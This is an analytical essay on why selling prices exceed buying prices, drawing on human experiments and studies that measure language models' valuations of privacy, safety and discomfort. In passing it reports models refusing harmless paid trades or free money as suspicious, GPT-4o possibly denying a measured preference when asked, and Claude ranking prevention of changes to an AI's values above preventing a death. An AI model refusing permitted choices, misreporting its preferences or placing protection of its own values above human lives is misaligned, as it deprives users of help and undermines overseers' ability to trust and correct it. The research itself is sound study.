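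In the theory of commitment costs, a person faces such a cost under five conditions: she is unsure of the value, expects to learn more, is willing to wait, would find the trade costly to reverse, and has to decide now although she might prefer to delay. Laboratory experiments often force a decision within the session, so the theory might explain part of the human gap.

Uncertainty also helps explain why the gap varies between goods. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* predicts that a sure sum of money would have equal buying and selling prices, because its value is known. The cash tokens at Cornell come close to testing this, and their two prices were the same. However, commitment costs alone may not fully explain the gap. Kling, List and Zhao, in *A Dynamic Explanation of the Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept Disparity*, explained their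 experimental results by combining these costs with a behavioural anomaly that weakened as people gained market experience.

### Responsibility for what happens next

Selling something can also make a person feel responsible for its fate. Hoffman and Spitzer describe an experiment that Rebecca Boyce and colleagues published in 1992, using Norfolk Island pines, houseplants that look like small pine trees. Buyers received $40, and sellers received $30 and a tree, so that owning a tree would not make sellers noticeably richer than buyers. After ten practice rounds, participants named real prices under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure.

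In one version, the experimenters announced that they would kill every tree a participant did not buy or keep. One participant, picked at random, watched and reported back to the others. In the other version, the experimenters killed no trees and did not tell participants what would happen to the trees.

| Mean price | WTP | WTA | WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fate of the trees not mentioned | $4.81 | $8.00 | 1.7 |
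| Remaining trees killed | $7.81 | $18.43 | 2.4 |

Boyce and colleagues attribute the higher prices in the second row to the value that people place on a tree's continued existence. That explains why both prices rose, but not why selling prices rose by $10.43 and buying prices by only $3.00. For buyers and sellers alike, the tree lived if they ended up with it and died otherwise. One plausible reason is that a seller hands a living tree to people who will kill it, while someone who declines to buy only fails to save one.

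Wealth is a poor explanation for the gap here. In the first version, buyers had $10 more in cash than sellers, more than the $8.00 sellers wanted. By the rule for consistent preferences, buyers should have offered at least $8.00 on average, but they offered $4.81.

Whether the larger gap in the second version is reasonable depends on whether helping to kill the tree is morally worse than failing to save it. Someone who judges actions only by their outcomes should name the same price in both roles, because the same tree dies either way. But many people who aren't confused about what is at stake think helping to kill is worse, which gives them a reason to ask for more as sellers.

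### A gap that shrinks as the stakes grow

*Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) derives a gap from axioms in which gains and losses count differently. It keeps the loss-aversion weight λ but lets it vary with the size and familiarity of the trade. The gap disappears as λ approaches 1. In an illustrative example, λ is 1.05 for one unit of a good and about 1.00002 for 100 units.

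Charles-Cadogan assumes this decline in λ rather than estimating it from data, so the model shows that a shrinking gap is possible, but not that one occurs. Its prediction also differs from the money × quality example, where the ratio rises from 1.05 for a 5% improvement to 2 for a doubling and 10 for a tenfold improvement. It is hard to tell from existing human studies which prediction is right, because high-stakes goods, such as health, are often also unfamiliar.

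### A respondent without an income

It is only clear that the budget argument applies to a language model when the prompt states a budget. Otherwise, the model might still answer as if it had an ordinary person's budget, but a researcher can't tell how large that budget is.

The rule about selling prices can become a test for models. It takes two conversations:

1. Tell the model that it has $100 and the item, and ask for its selling price. Suppose it answers $30.
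2. In a new conversation, tell it that it has $130 and no item, and ask for its buying price.

If the model has consistent preferences and no uncertainty about the item's value to it, the second answer should also be $30, even if the item is irreplaceable. If the second answer is $15, the budget does not explain the gap. Giving buyers and sellers the same budget, as the earlier clean test does, is good enough for small goods but would not remove all of the budget effect for irreplaceable ones.

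Other changes to the prompt would test the remaining reasons. Raising the budget from $100 to $1,000 should raise both prices for something irreplaceable and hardly change them for a mug. If the price of a mug also rises tenfold, the model's answer is probably a fraction of whatever sum the prompt mentions. Adding that an identical item is on sale nearby for $6 should bring both prices down to $6 or less. Adding a free right to undo the trade should shrink any gap that comes from commitment costs. Adding a sentence about what happens to unsold trees would repeat the experiment by Boyce and colleagues, and could show whether a model sets a higher selling price when selling would make it complicit in harm. Avoiding complicity doesn't depend on having an income, so this reason may apply to models more easily than the others.

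Malberg and colleagues (20 models, 2024) and Tak and colleagues (four small models, 2026) did not vary budgets or offer substitutes. Sun and colleagues' gift-card comparison changed only the source of the money, and only for purchases. It is unclear whether anyone else has tested the predictions about budgets and substitutes on a language model.

Even a model that passed all these tests might only be describing the hypothetical owner in the prompt. The researcher chose the $100, and a different sum would give a different gap. A model could correctly work out what a person with $100 and an irreplaceable view should charge, as it could in an economics exam, without caring about views at all.

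The objection is convincing for any single gap, but less so for a pattern across many prompts. In the money × quality example, the prices change with the budget while the ranking of money against quality stays the same. A researcher could look for such a ranking by giving the model different budgets and different owners, such as a retired teacher and a property developer. If the ranking changes with the owner, it belongs to the character in the prompt. If it stays the same for owners who ought to disagree, it probably comes from the model, although it might still be a habit of calculation rather than a value.

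## Privacy, safety margins and other goods without a market price

The fair-price view relies on shop prices. A stranger reading a user's messages has no shop price, and neither does an hour of hunger, so this view can't be used to work out what number a model should give. Hanemann's argument, by contrast, implies a wide gap for things that nothing else can replace. Horowitz and McConnell found their highest ratios for public goods and for health and safety, so a model that imitates people should show its largest gaps for goods like these.

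When a good has no market price, a model may still rely on monetary figures for related things. Its training text probably contains compensation payments for data breaches, subscription fees for private email and government figures for the value of preventing a death. Any of these could anchor both its willingness-to-pay and willingness-to-accept answers.

### Two gift cards at a shopping mall

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) ran the best-known experiment on privacy, reported in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, without asking anyone to name a price. They offered real gift cards to 349 women shopping at a mall near Pittsburgh as a reward for filling in a survey. One card held $10 and was anonymous. The other held $12, but the researchers would link the shopper's name to whatever she bought with it.

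Some shoppers received the anonymous card and could swap it for the $12 card, which amounts to selling their purchase data for $2. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the anonymous one, which amounts to paying $2 for privacy. Two other groups chose between the two cards.

| Starting point | Share who ended up with the anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Given the anonymous $10 card | 52.1% |
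| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described second | 26.7% |
| Given the identified $12 card | 9.7% |

Every shopper in the table chose between the same two outcomes, $10 with privacy or $12 without it. The budget argument accounts for a gap only when owners and buyers face different outcomes, so it can't explain this one. The shoppers also understood the cards. In a control group offered a $12 anonymous card or a $10 identified one, 95.7% took the anonymous card, which was better in both respects.

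Part of the effect may come from the order in which the shoppers read about the cards. Those who started with a card read its description first. Among the free choosers, order alone moved the share by 15.5 percentage points, more than a third of the 42.4-point difference between the two groups of owners.

Discussions of this experiment often quote a ratio of 5.47. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, cites it as evidence that the gap is larger for privacy than for any other good, and compares it with a typical ratio of 2.92. The figure comes from the discussion at the end of Acquisti and colleagues' paper, where they assume that privacy was worth exactly $2 to everyone who chose the anonymous card and nothing to everyone else. The average value is then 0.52 × $2 = $1.04 for those who started with privacy and about $0.19 for those who started without it, which gives a ratio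 of $1.04/$0.19 = 5.47.

The ratio depends heavily on the value assumed for shoppers who gave up their privacy. If privacy was worth $1 to them, the averages become $1.52 and $1.10, and the ratio falls to 1.4. The comparison with 2.92 is also too narrow, because that is Horowitz and McConnell's average for ordinary private goods, and their averages for public goods and for health and safety were above 10. The experiment is strong evidence that the starting point changes people's choices about privacy, but weak evidence about the size of the gap in dollars.

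### Selling prices from $2 to $80 a month

Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans for *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month to allow access to it. They call this 16-fold gap a "superendowment effect". Because these are medians, a few very high selling prices can't explain the gap. Respondents demanded more when reminded that the data included health records than when reminded that it included demographic details.

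Other surveys and experiments give very different amounts. Prince (2020) estimated the monthly payment that people in several countries would want for letting a platform share particular facts about them. Carrascal, Riederer and colleagues (2011), in *Your browsing behavior for a Big Mac*, ran auctions with 168 web users in Spain, in which the lowest bidder sold a piece of personal information for the second-lowest bid. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical plans and used their choices to estimate how much they valued each privacy feature.

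| Source | What people priced | Buying price | Selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winegar and Sunstein | Privacy of personal data, per month | $5 | $80 |
| Prince | Sharing a bank balance, per month | | $8.44 |
| Prince | Sharing one's location, per month | | $1.82 |
| Carrascal and colleagues | Browsing history, per sale | | €7 |
| Carrascal and colleagues | Age, gender, address and economic status, per sale | | €25 |
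| Zou | No human review of AI conversations, per month | $11.20 | |

Zou's buying price is higher than Prince's selling price for a bank balance, the reverse of the usual gap, but the two figures concern different data, people and methods. Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) had already set out to avoid this problem by measuring, in one experiment, what people would pay to protect personal information and what they would accept to sell it.

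It is less clear why the gap for privacy can be so wide. Cofone attributes people's odd privacy choices to uncertainty about how companies will use their data and what harm might follow. If he is right, some of the gap could be a commitment cost of the kind that Zhao and Kling describe, since nobody can reliably take back data once a company has it. Shane Frederick, who co-wrote the price-tag experiment with candy, offered another explanation in an email that Acquisti and colleagues quote. He suggested that sellers name a high price partly to signal that their dignity is not for sale, and that buyers name a low one partly because they reject the idea that they should have to pay for full privacy.

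### A free lunch with a risk of food poisoning

The most useful comparison for safety comes from a single laboratory, where Shogren and colleagues auctioned candy bars and then a safer lunch to the same students. Buying and selling prices for the candy bars converged within a few rounds.

Buyers in the second auction had $15 and an ordinary meal with the usual small chance of contamination. They bid to swap that meal for one the laboratory had screened, which had a 1 in 100 million chance of causing illness. Sellers had the screened meal and named the payment they would want for eating the ordinary one. Everyone had to eat lunch before leaving with the money. After ten rounds, the experimenters told the students how likely the illness was, what its symptoms were and what a mild case cost on average. Each group bid over the risk from one of five pathogens.

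The table gives average prices for the last four rounds. The final column leaves out the highest and lowest bid in each group.

| Pathogen | WTP | WTA | WTA/WTP | WTA/WTP without extreme bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Campylobacter* | $0.86 | $3.03 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| *Salmonella* | $0.55 | $1.62 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | $0.84 | $56.20 | 67 | 3.7 |
| *Trichinella spiralis* | $0.81 | $18.00 | 22 | 6.6 |
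| *Clostridium perfringens* | $0.42 | $2.21 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

For *Staphylococcus*, the ratio of 67 comes almost entirely from one seller out of 15, who must have asked for about $800. Without the extreme bids the ratio is 3.7, and the difference between buyers and sellers was not statistically significant with or without them. For *Trichinella*, the difference became significant only after Shogren and colleagues removed the extremes, because one huge bid raises the average but also makes it less certain. The other three gaps were significant either way. A ratio of roughly 2 to 7 is therefore a fairer benchmark for this kind of risk than the raw averages.

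Shogren and colleagues also ran the auction with university mugs. Sellers asked for nearly three times as much as buyers offered in the first round. By the fourth round the averages differed by a few percent, whether or not the experimenters announced that identical mugs were on sale outside the door. This contradicts the Cornell result, in which the gap did not narrow. A critic replied that the auctions were not a true test of the endowment effect, as Shogren and colleagues acknowledged in a later exchange. Still, the same procedure closed the gap for mugs and candy and left most of it in place for the risk of illness.

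A risk with no market price can still have something like a fair price, based on its expected cost. The students learned that the annual chance of salmonella poisoning was 1 in 125, or about 1 in 137,000 per meal, that a mild case cost $220 and that 1 in 1,000 of those who fell ill died. The expected cost of a mild case is then less than a fifth of a cent per meal. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the risk of dying adds about 7 cents. A model that did this calculation would give a price of 7 or 8 cents as both buyer and seller, far below both prices the students gave. A model could therefore show no gap for safety simply because it calculated the expected cost.

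### What six models accepted for a user's discomfort

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models price several things that people seldom trade directly. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and newer models have since overtaken all six.

Each prompt had the model act as an assistant that makes decisions for a user. In the waiting scenario, the user has arrived for an appointment and can get a partial refund by starting later. In the other scenarios, the user can earn money by walking to a different location, by waiting for a food delivery with nothing to eat at home, or by taking an electric shock in an experiment. The prompt gives the shock's strength as a percentage of the most pain the user is willing to bear. The model could answer only yes or no.

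For each discomfort in the table, Cedro and colleagues varied the reward from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps and asked about each amount five times. They then fitted a curve to the answers and defined the model's price as the reward it would accept half the time.

| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
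| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

GPT-4o let the user take the shock only once the offer reached almost €150, while four other models accepted less than €5. Mixtral refused at every price, and it also turned down €1,000 for a shock at 10% of the user's tolerance. However, it accepted less than 10 cents for the user to go hungry for an hour.

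If the models shared a reference price for these discomforts, their answers should have been closer together. Even for an hour's wait, where hourly wages offer an obvious comparison, the highest price is 55 times the lowest. But Cedro and colleagues did not include ordinary shop goods, such as mugs, so it is uncertain whether the same six models would have agreed more closely on those.

Small changes to the waiting prompt also affected the prices. GPT-4o's price fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user described the decision in the first person. Mixtral's rose from €7.95 to €31.98 when the appointment was with a doctor. Llama accepted €0.96 in English, but in Chinese it refused every reward up to €1,000.

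All of these are selling prices, because the user starts with a prompt appointment or without pain, and the money compensates for giving that up. The study therefore can't show whether selling and buying prices differ. To measure a gap, a researcher would also need a version in which the user already faces an hour's wait and the assistant can spend the user's money to avoid it. If Llama spent up to €0.96, its buying and selling prices would match, while a limit of €0.32 would make its selling price three times its buying price.

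The missing buying price is hard to fill in from other studies. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) puts GPT-4o's value of travel time at $7.92 an hour, which could be read as a buying price somewhat above the €5.32 it accepted for a wait. However, the travel figure is an average over simulated travellers with stated incomes, and time spent travelling may be valued differently from time in a waiting room with snacks. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, which shares two authors with *Cash or Comfort*, gives buying prices but no selling prices.

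### Refusals and the averages they distort

Mixtral's refusal of the shock looks like a protest response, in which someone objects to the trade itself by refusing to name a price or by naming an absurdly high one. People give such answers too. In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024), 330 of 6,325 participants, about 5%, said that no amount would persuade them to share their purchase data. Carrascal and colleagues let participants skip any auction, partly because even a very high bid reveals that someone has something to hide.

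A refusal can also be an accurate valuation, as it was for the person whom no sum could compensate for worse air. A model may instead refuse because training taught it never to consent to physical harm on someone's behalf, whatever the payment, or because of an accident of wording. Wording is the most likely explanation for Llama's behaviour in Chinese, since a principled objection to waiting an hour would apply in every language.

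Researchers have to decide how to count refusals before they can calculate an average, and that decision can affect the average more than all the other answers combined. Cedro and colleagues report an average price of €192.96 for the shock, which counts Mixtral's refusal as €1,000, the highest reward they offered.

| Treatment of Mixtral's refusal | Price for the shock across the six models |
|---|---|
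| Counted as €1,000 | €192.96 |
| Counted as €10,000 | €1,692.96 |
| Left out | €31.55 |
| Kept as the highest answer, median instead of mean | about €3.30 |

The same cap gives Mixtral the highest average of any model, €252.72 across the four discomforts, although it ranks fourth by average position across the columns. Without the shock, its average is €3.63.

Leaving refusals out also affects the result. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) asked thirty models about their attitude to risk, 180 times each, and counted how often each model declined to answer. It then calculated the shares of cautious and adventurous answers among the remaining replies. It reports the refusal counts alongside those shares, so readers can tell when a percentage is based on only a few replies. An average price without such a count could hide that a model would hardly ever agree to the trade.

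Protests distort a gap more than a single price because they push the two prices in opposite directions and by unequal amounts. A seller who objects may name an enormous price or refuse to name one, but a buyer who objects can't offer less than zero. Suppose 19 of 20 sellers want $10 for some piece of privacy and one refuses to sell, while 19 of 20 buyers offer $5 and one offers nothing in protest. If the refusal is counted as $1,000, the averages are $59.50 and $4.75, a ratio of 12.5. Without the two protesters, the ratio is 2. One protester in twenty is close to the rate in the Amazon experiment, so an ordinary amount of protest could make a gap similar to the one for mugs look larger than the average for health and safety.

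### A paired test with one safeguard

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have asked a language model for both a buying and a selling price for privacy or for a reduction in risk. Tak and colleagues asked for both prices, but only for small consumer goods. The nearest attempt is *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), a benchmark that offers simulated people the gift-card swap, starting from each of the two cards. The swap has a fixed price of $2, so the agents don't name their own. Agents that simulate people well should reproduce the human pattern. This would show that they can predict people's choices, but not how an assistant would treat a real user's data.

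The gift-card design adapts well to an assistant. The safeguard could be a setting that stops human reviewers from reading the user's conversations, the feature that Zou's respondents valued at $11.20 a month. The assistant manages the user's account and a small monthly budget, and it pays or receives a sum of money, x, if it changes the setting.

| Version | Starting point | If the assistant declines | If the assistant accepts |
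|---|---|---|---|
| Removing | Safeguard on, $50 | Safeguard on, $50 | Safeguard off, $50 + x |
| Adding | Safeguard off, $50 + x | Safeguard off, $50 + x | Safeguard on, $50 |

When x is $10, both versions offer a choice between $50 with the safeguard and $60 without it. An assistant that cares only about where the user ends up should choose the same outcome in each, at every value of x. The experiment would run as follows:

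1. Offer ten values of x, from $1 to $1,000, and ask for a yes or a no each time.
2. Add a third version with no starting setting, in which the assistant picks one of the two outcomes. Vary which outcome comes first, since order alone affected the shoppers' choices.
3. Say that the provider switched the safeguard on or off at random and that the user hasn't seen the setting. Otherwise the assistant could reasonably infer that a user whose safeguard is on wants to keep it.
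4. Include an offer that is better in every way, such as the safeguard plus an extra $10. All six models in *Cash or Comfort* turned down or undervalued free money in at least one scenario, and some remarked that it was suspicious. A model that refuses this offer is reacting to the deal, so its other refusals may not concern privacy.
5. Allow "I won't decide this for the user" as an answer, and report how often the model gives it in each version.

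With ten wordings and 20 fresh conversations per wording, the three versions need 3 × 10 × 10 × 20 = 6,000 conversations per model, plus a few hundred for the fourth step. The selling and buying prices are the values of x at which the assistant removes and adds the safeguard, respectively, half the time. If the assistant removes the safeguard only for $40 or more but adds it only for $10 or less, the ratio is 4, and neither the user's budget nor the lack of a substitute can explain it.

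Repeating the adding version with a starting balance of $50 at every x would reintroduce the budget limit. A gap that appears only in that repeat comes from what the user can afford. If a gap in the main test disappears with the third step but returns when the prompt leaves out the random setting, the assistant was treating the existing setting as the user's wish, which is sensible and has little to do with ownership.

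Some models may refuse to remove the safeguard at any price but also decline to add it for $5. The researcher can then tell the model that the user has agreed in advance to either outcome. If the refusals stop, the model was refusing because it lacked permission. If they continue, it may have a rule against weakening protection, much as people wanted extra money to hand over a tree that the experimenters would kill. Either way, the researcher should count refusals separately and leave them out of the average.

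The same design works for a margin of safety, such as a backup that lowers the chance of losing the user's files this year from 2% to 1%. If replacing the files would cost $500, the backup saves $5 on average, so an assistant that simply calculates should value it at about $5 whether adding or removing it. If the assistant pays up to $5 to add the backup but asks for $50 to remove it, its buying price matches the calculation, and the extra $45 in its selling price needs another explanation.

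## Whether either price can serve as a scale of value

An assistant that would pay $5 to add a backup but wants $50 to remove it has two prices for the same protection, and a researcher who wants to put the assistant's values on a single scale has to decide which, if either, to use. To build such a scale, the researcher finds a price in money for everything the model cares about. Dividing one price by another gives an exchange rate, the amount of one thing that the model treats as worth one unit of another. If a model prices an hour of a user's time at $20 and a month of the user's privacy at $10, the researcher can infer that it treats an hour as worth two months of privacy, without asking it to compare the two directly. For 100 goods, the researcher needs only 100 prices instead of 4,950 pairwise comparisons.

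### When the gap changes the exchange rates

A gap doesn't affect exchange rates if WTA/WTP is the same for every good. If a model's WTA is always three times its WTP, the factor of three cancels when one good's WTA is divided by another's.

The trouble starts when the ratio differs between goods:

| Good | WTP | WTA | WTA/WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | 2 |
| B | $5 | $40 | 8 |

A is worth two Bs at buying prices but half a B at selling prices, so even their ranking changes. In general, the selling-price exchange rate is the buying-price rate multiplied by A's ratio of selling to buying price and divided by B's, which here gives 2 × 2/8 = 0.5.

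People's ratios of selling price to buying price vary between goods. If a private good and a public good had the same buying price and the average ratios that Horowitz and McConnell found, the public good's selling price would be about 3.6 times the private good's. A model that imitated people would have the same problem whenever a researcher compared something sold in shops with something like clean air.

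Neither rate predicts what happens when someone swaps one good for the other. An owner of A would sell it for $20 and would pay $5 for each B, so she wants four Bs in exchange, if extra copies are worth as much as the first. On the same assumption, an owner of B would sell it for $40 and would pay $10 for each A, so she wants four As. A is therefore worth four Bs to someone who is losing it and a quarter of a B to someone who is gaining it. Both owners would refuse a one-for-one swap, as most of Knetsch's students did with their mugs and chocolate.

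### What each kind of gap costs an agent

Suppose an agent would sell an item for $9 and buy it for $12. A trader can buy the item for $9 and sell it back for $12, leaving the agent with the same item and $3 less. The trader can repeat this until the agent notices or runs out of money. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. At Qwen3-4B's average prices, each cycle would cost the model $2.72, and a balance of $50 would be almost gone after 18 cycles.

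With the usual gap, the agent buys at $9 and sells at $12, so the same trader would lose $3 a cycle. The agent loses only by trading too little. If the item costs $10.50 everywhere, the agent won't buy it or sell one it already has. If the item is worth between $9 and $12 to the agent, each missed trade costs it at most $1.50.

The usual gap also protects the agent in longer chains of swaps. The agent gives up an item only for one whose buying price is at least the selling price of the item it has. Since an item's selling price is above its buying price, every swap moves the agent to an item with a higher buying price, so no chain can lead back to the start.

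The usual and reversed gaps also affect the scale differently. Suppose $10 lies between an agent's buying and selling prices for an item. An agent with the usual gap declines both trades at $10, which leaves open whether the item or the money is better and makes the scale imprecise. An agent with the reversed gap picks the item when asked as a buyer and the $10 when asked as a seller, which is a contradiction.

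Stated prices don't prove that a model would complete the cycle of trades. Someone who buys a new car and sells it a year later for less than he paid isn't the victim of a money pump, because he used the car and had no better offer. A model might also stop if the earlier trades appeared in the same conversation. The proper test is to offer it the whole sequence and count how many cycles it completes.

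An agent with the usual gap can still lose money if a trader can change what it counts as its own. Suppose it would pay $9 for a subscription. If a company first gives it a free month and the agent treats cancelling as a loss, the company might then be able to charge $12. The pen experiment by Smitizsky and colleagues suggests that this trick works poorly on people, since participants offered about as much to keep a pen as to buy one.

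### Prices inferred from hotel rooms, road trips and votes

Researchers who put a model's values on a scale mostly give it many choices and work out which prices would best explain those choices, rather than asking it for a price.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (February 2026) used a set of hotel rooms from an earlier study of human guests in Hong Kong. The rooms differed in six features and in price, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. The model acted as an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions and chose one room from each of 240 pairs. The researchers then fitted a logit to its choices. A logit is a standard formula that scores each room and predicts that the higher-scoring one is more likely to be chosen. The price of a feature is the amount it adds to the score divided by the amount one extra dollar subtracts. If a harbour view adds 0.4 and each extra HK$100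 subtracts 0.1, the view is worth HK$400.

| WTP per night, HK$ | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Free smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

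The human guests valued club access at about 0.6 of a harbour view. The ratio was 3.2 for Gemini, 3.7 for Llama and nearly 12 for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o's figure for the view was too uncertain to distinguish from zero in this run. The club's description mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, which may explain part of the difference. Without those words, Llama's price for the club fell to HK$864. The researchers see this as an opening for manipulation, but some drop is reasonable because club access is worth less without a free breakfast.

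The experiment also shows how money can fail as a unit of value. When the prompt said that the user was on a business trip and the company was paying, Gemini's price for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562 a night. A price is the value of a feature divided by the value of a dollar, so it becomes very large when the user no longer cares what the room costs. The exchange rate between the club and the view changed far less, from 3.2 to 5.4, because the value of a dollar cancels out. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and no price for any feature could explain its choices.

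The researchers had to drop four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Haiku. These models tended to pick whichever room came first, and in some of the fitted formulas, a higher price made a room more likely to be chosen.

*Valuing Time in Silicon*, from September 2025, applied a similar method to driving. GPT-4o ranked 13 trips that differed in cost, time and whether there were trucks on the road. It ranked them as 128 kinds of traveller, each with a stated income, sex, age, education and reason for travelling, and the researchers collected 60 rankings for each condition. They calculated the value of an hour by dividing the effect of an extra hour on the fitted score by the effect of an extra dollar. GPT-4o's average of $7.92 is within the range of $6.02 to $10.56 for people who had ranked the same trips.

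The agreement depends on that menu. The researchers also multiplied the trips' costs while keeping their times the same. Their published regression implies a value of time for a simulated woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is driving on business. Her hour is worth about $11 when the menu's average price is $9.70 per hour saved, $28 when it is $29.10 and $43 when it is $48.50. Costs rose fivefold and the value of time nearly fourfold. If GPT-4o had ignored the costs and ranked the trips in the same order every time, the value would have risen exactly fivefold. Estimates for people also rise with the menu's prices, but a value that follows them this closely is hard to put on a fixed scale.

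In the most recent study of this kind, *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) asked six models to advise a household on how to vote on a public good, cleaner rivers and lakes, funded by a five-year tax. They took the survey from a study of real households and varied the tax from $20 to $3,000 a year. Since nobody knows the right answer, they checked whether the models' advice changed as economic theory predicts. Support should fall as the tax rises, a larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one it includes, and richer households should be willing to pay more.

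The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every check that could be scored. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the simplest one. In September 2026 it voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers for a household with an income of $75,000, even at $3,000 a year, so its votes did not yield a price. But when Alexander and Kling had earlier asked it for the highest acceptable tax at an income of $100,000, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650.

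Claude Sonnet 5's values averaged about four times the human ones, with multiples ranging from 2.8 to 5.6 across the nine scenarios. If the multiple had been the same for every improvement, Claude's exchange rates between improvements would all have matched people's. Because it varied, only some did. For the household's own watershed, Claude valued bringing all water up to the second-best of six quality levels at 1.57 times a general improvement of one level, almost the same as the human ratio of 1.56. But it valued bringing all water up to the third-best level at 1.06 times that improvement, compared with 0.69 for people.

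### Exchange rates without money

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, don't need money as the common unit. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. Each pair appeared in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which every outcome x has an average value μ(x) and some random variation σ(x) around it. The predicted chance that the language model prefers x to y is

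P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ turns the difference into a probability. Two outcomes with the same average value give 50%. A larger difference, or less variation, brings the probability closer to 0 or 100%.

To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity N of each good and fitted the curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where b is the value of a single unit and a is how fast the value grows with quantity. They then calculated the exchange rate between two goods from the quantities at which their values are equal. Their best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. GPT-4o may deny this preference if asked directly.

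The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to a. If two goods have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of (difference in b)/a. With a difference in b of 1, the rate is 2.7 when a is 1 but 55 when a is 0.25. When a is low, the model values 100 lives hardly more than 10, so it could appear to value one country's lives at dozens of times another's even though its preference between the countries is mild. A reader therefore needs to know a to interpret the 10-to-1 rate, though this doesn't show that the rate is wrong.

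All four studies leave out the selling price, and their prompts imply different starting points:

| Study | Starting point | Closest role in the mug experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel rooms | The user has no booking and gets one of two rooms | Chooser |
| Travel time | The driver has no route yet, and the slowest one is free | Chooser, or buyer if the free route is the default |
| Water quality | The household has today's water and keeps its money unless the vote passes | Buyer |
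| *Utility Engineering* | None | Chooser |

The fitted formulas also assume there is no gap. The hotel formula has one number for the view, so gaining a view and losing one count equally. To look for a gap, the researchers could tell the model that the user has already booked one of the two rooms and ask whether the user should switch. If the view is worth HK$264 to a user who would gain it and HK$600 to one who would lose it, the formula needs a separate number for each.

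### Rates that move with the task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether exchange rates like these are a property of the model or depend on the situation. They ran a smaller version of Mazeika and colleagues' experiment on five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model compared 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, animals saved, sums of money and the model's own shutdown. It did this both with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices.

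The broad ranking of outcomes was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two contexts, so a model that put saving a life above receiving money in an essay did the same on Reddit. The exchange rates were less stable. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the highest rate across the five contexts by the lowest. The median ratio was 2.47, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. In a school essay, Claude put preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when given no context.

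The median compares the two most extreme of five contexts. Between two typical contexts, rates differed by a factor of about 1.55. For a tenth of the pairs, the extremes differed more than 20-fold, partly because a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. A model writing a Reddit post may also be choosing what would suit Reddit. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in preferences from the model's guess about what the user expects.

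Even the typical factor by which prices change between contexts matters when measuring a gap. The human gap between selling and buying prices for ordinary goods is a factor of 2 or 3. If a researcher collected the buying price in a shopping task and the selling price in an essay, the change in context could produce much of a gap that size, even if ownership had no effect.

Their design also sets a zero point, an outcome called "no change", and includes both getting and owing the same sums. A researcher could use the published values to divide the drop from no change to owing $10,000 by the rise from no change to getting $10,000. This ratio would estimate loss aversion for money in each context, though owing money isn't quite the same as losing it. Claude gave more weight to outcomes involving debt when writing for Reddit, so the ratio might not be stable either.

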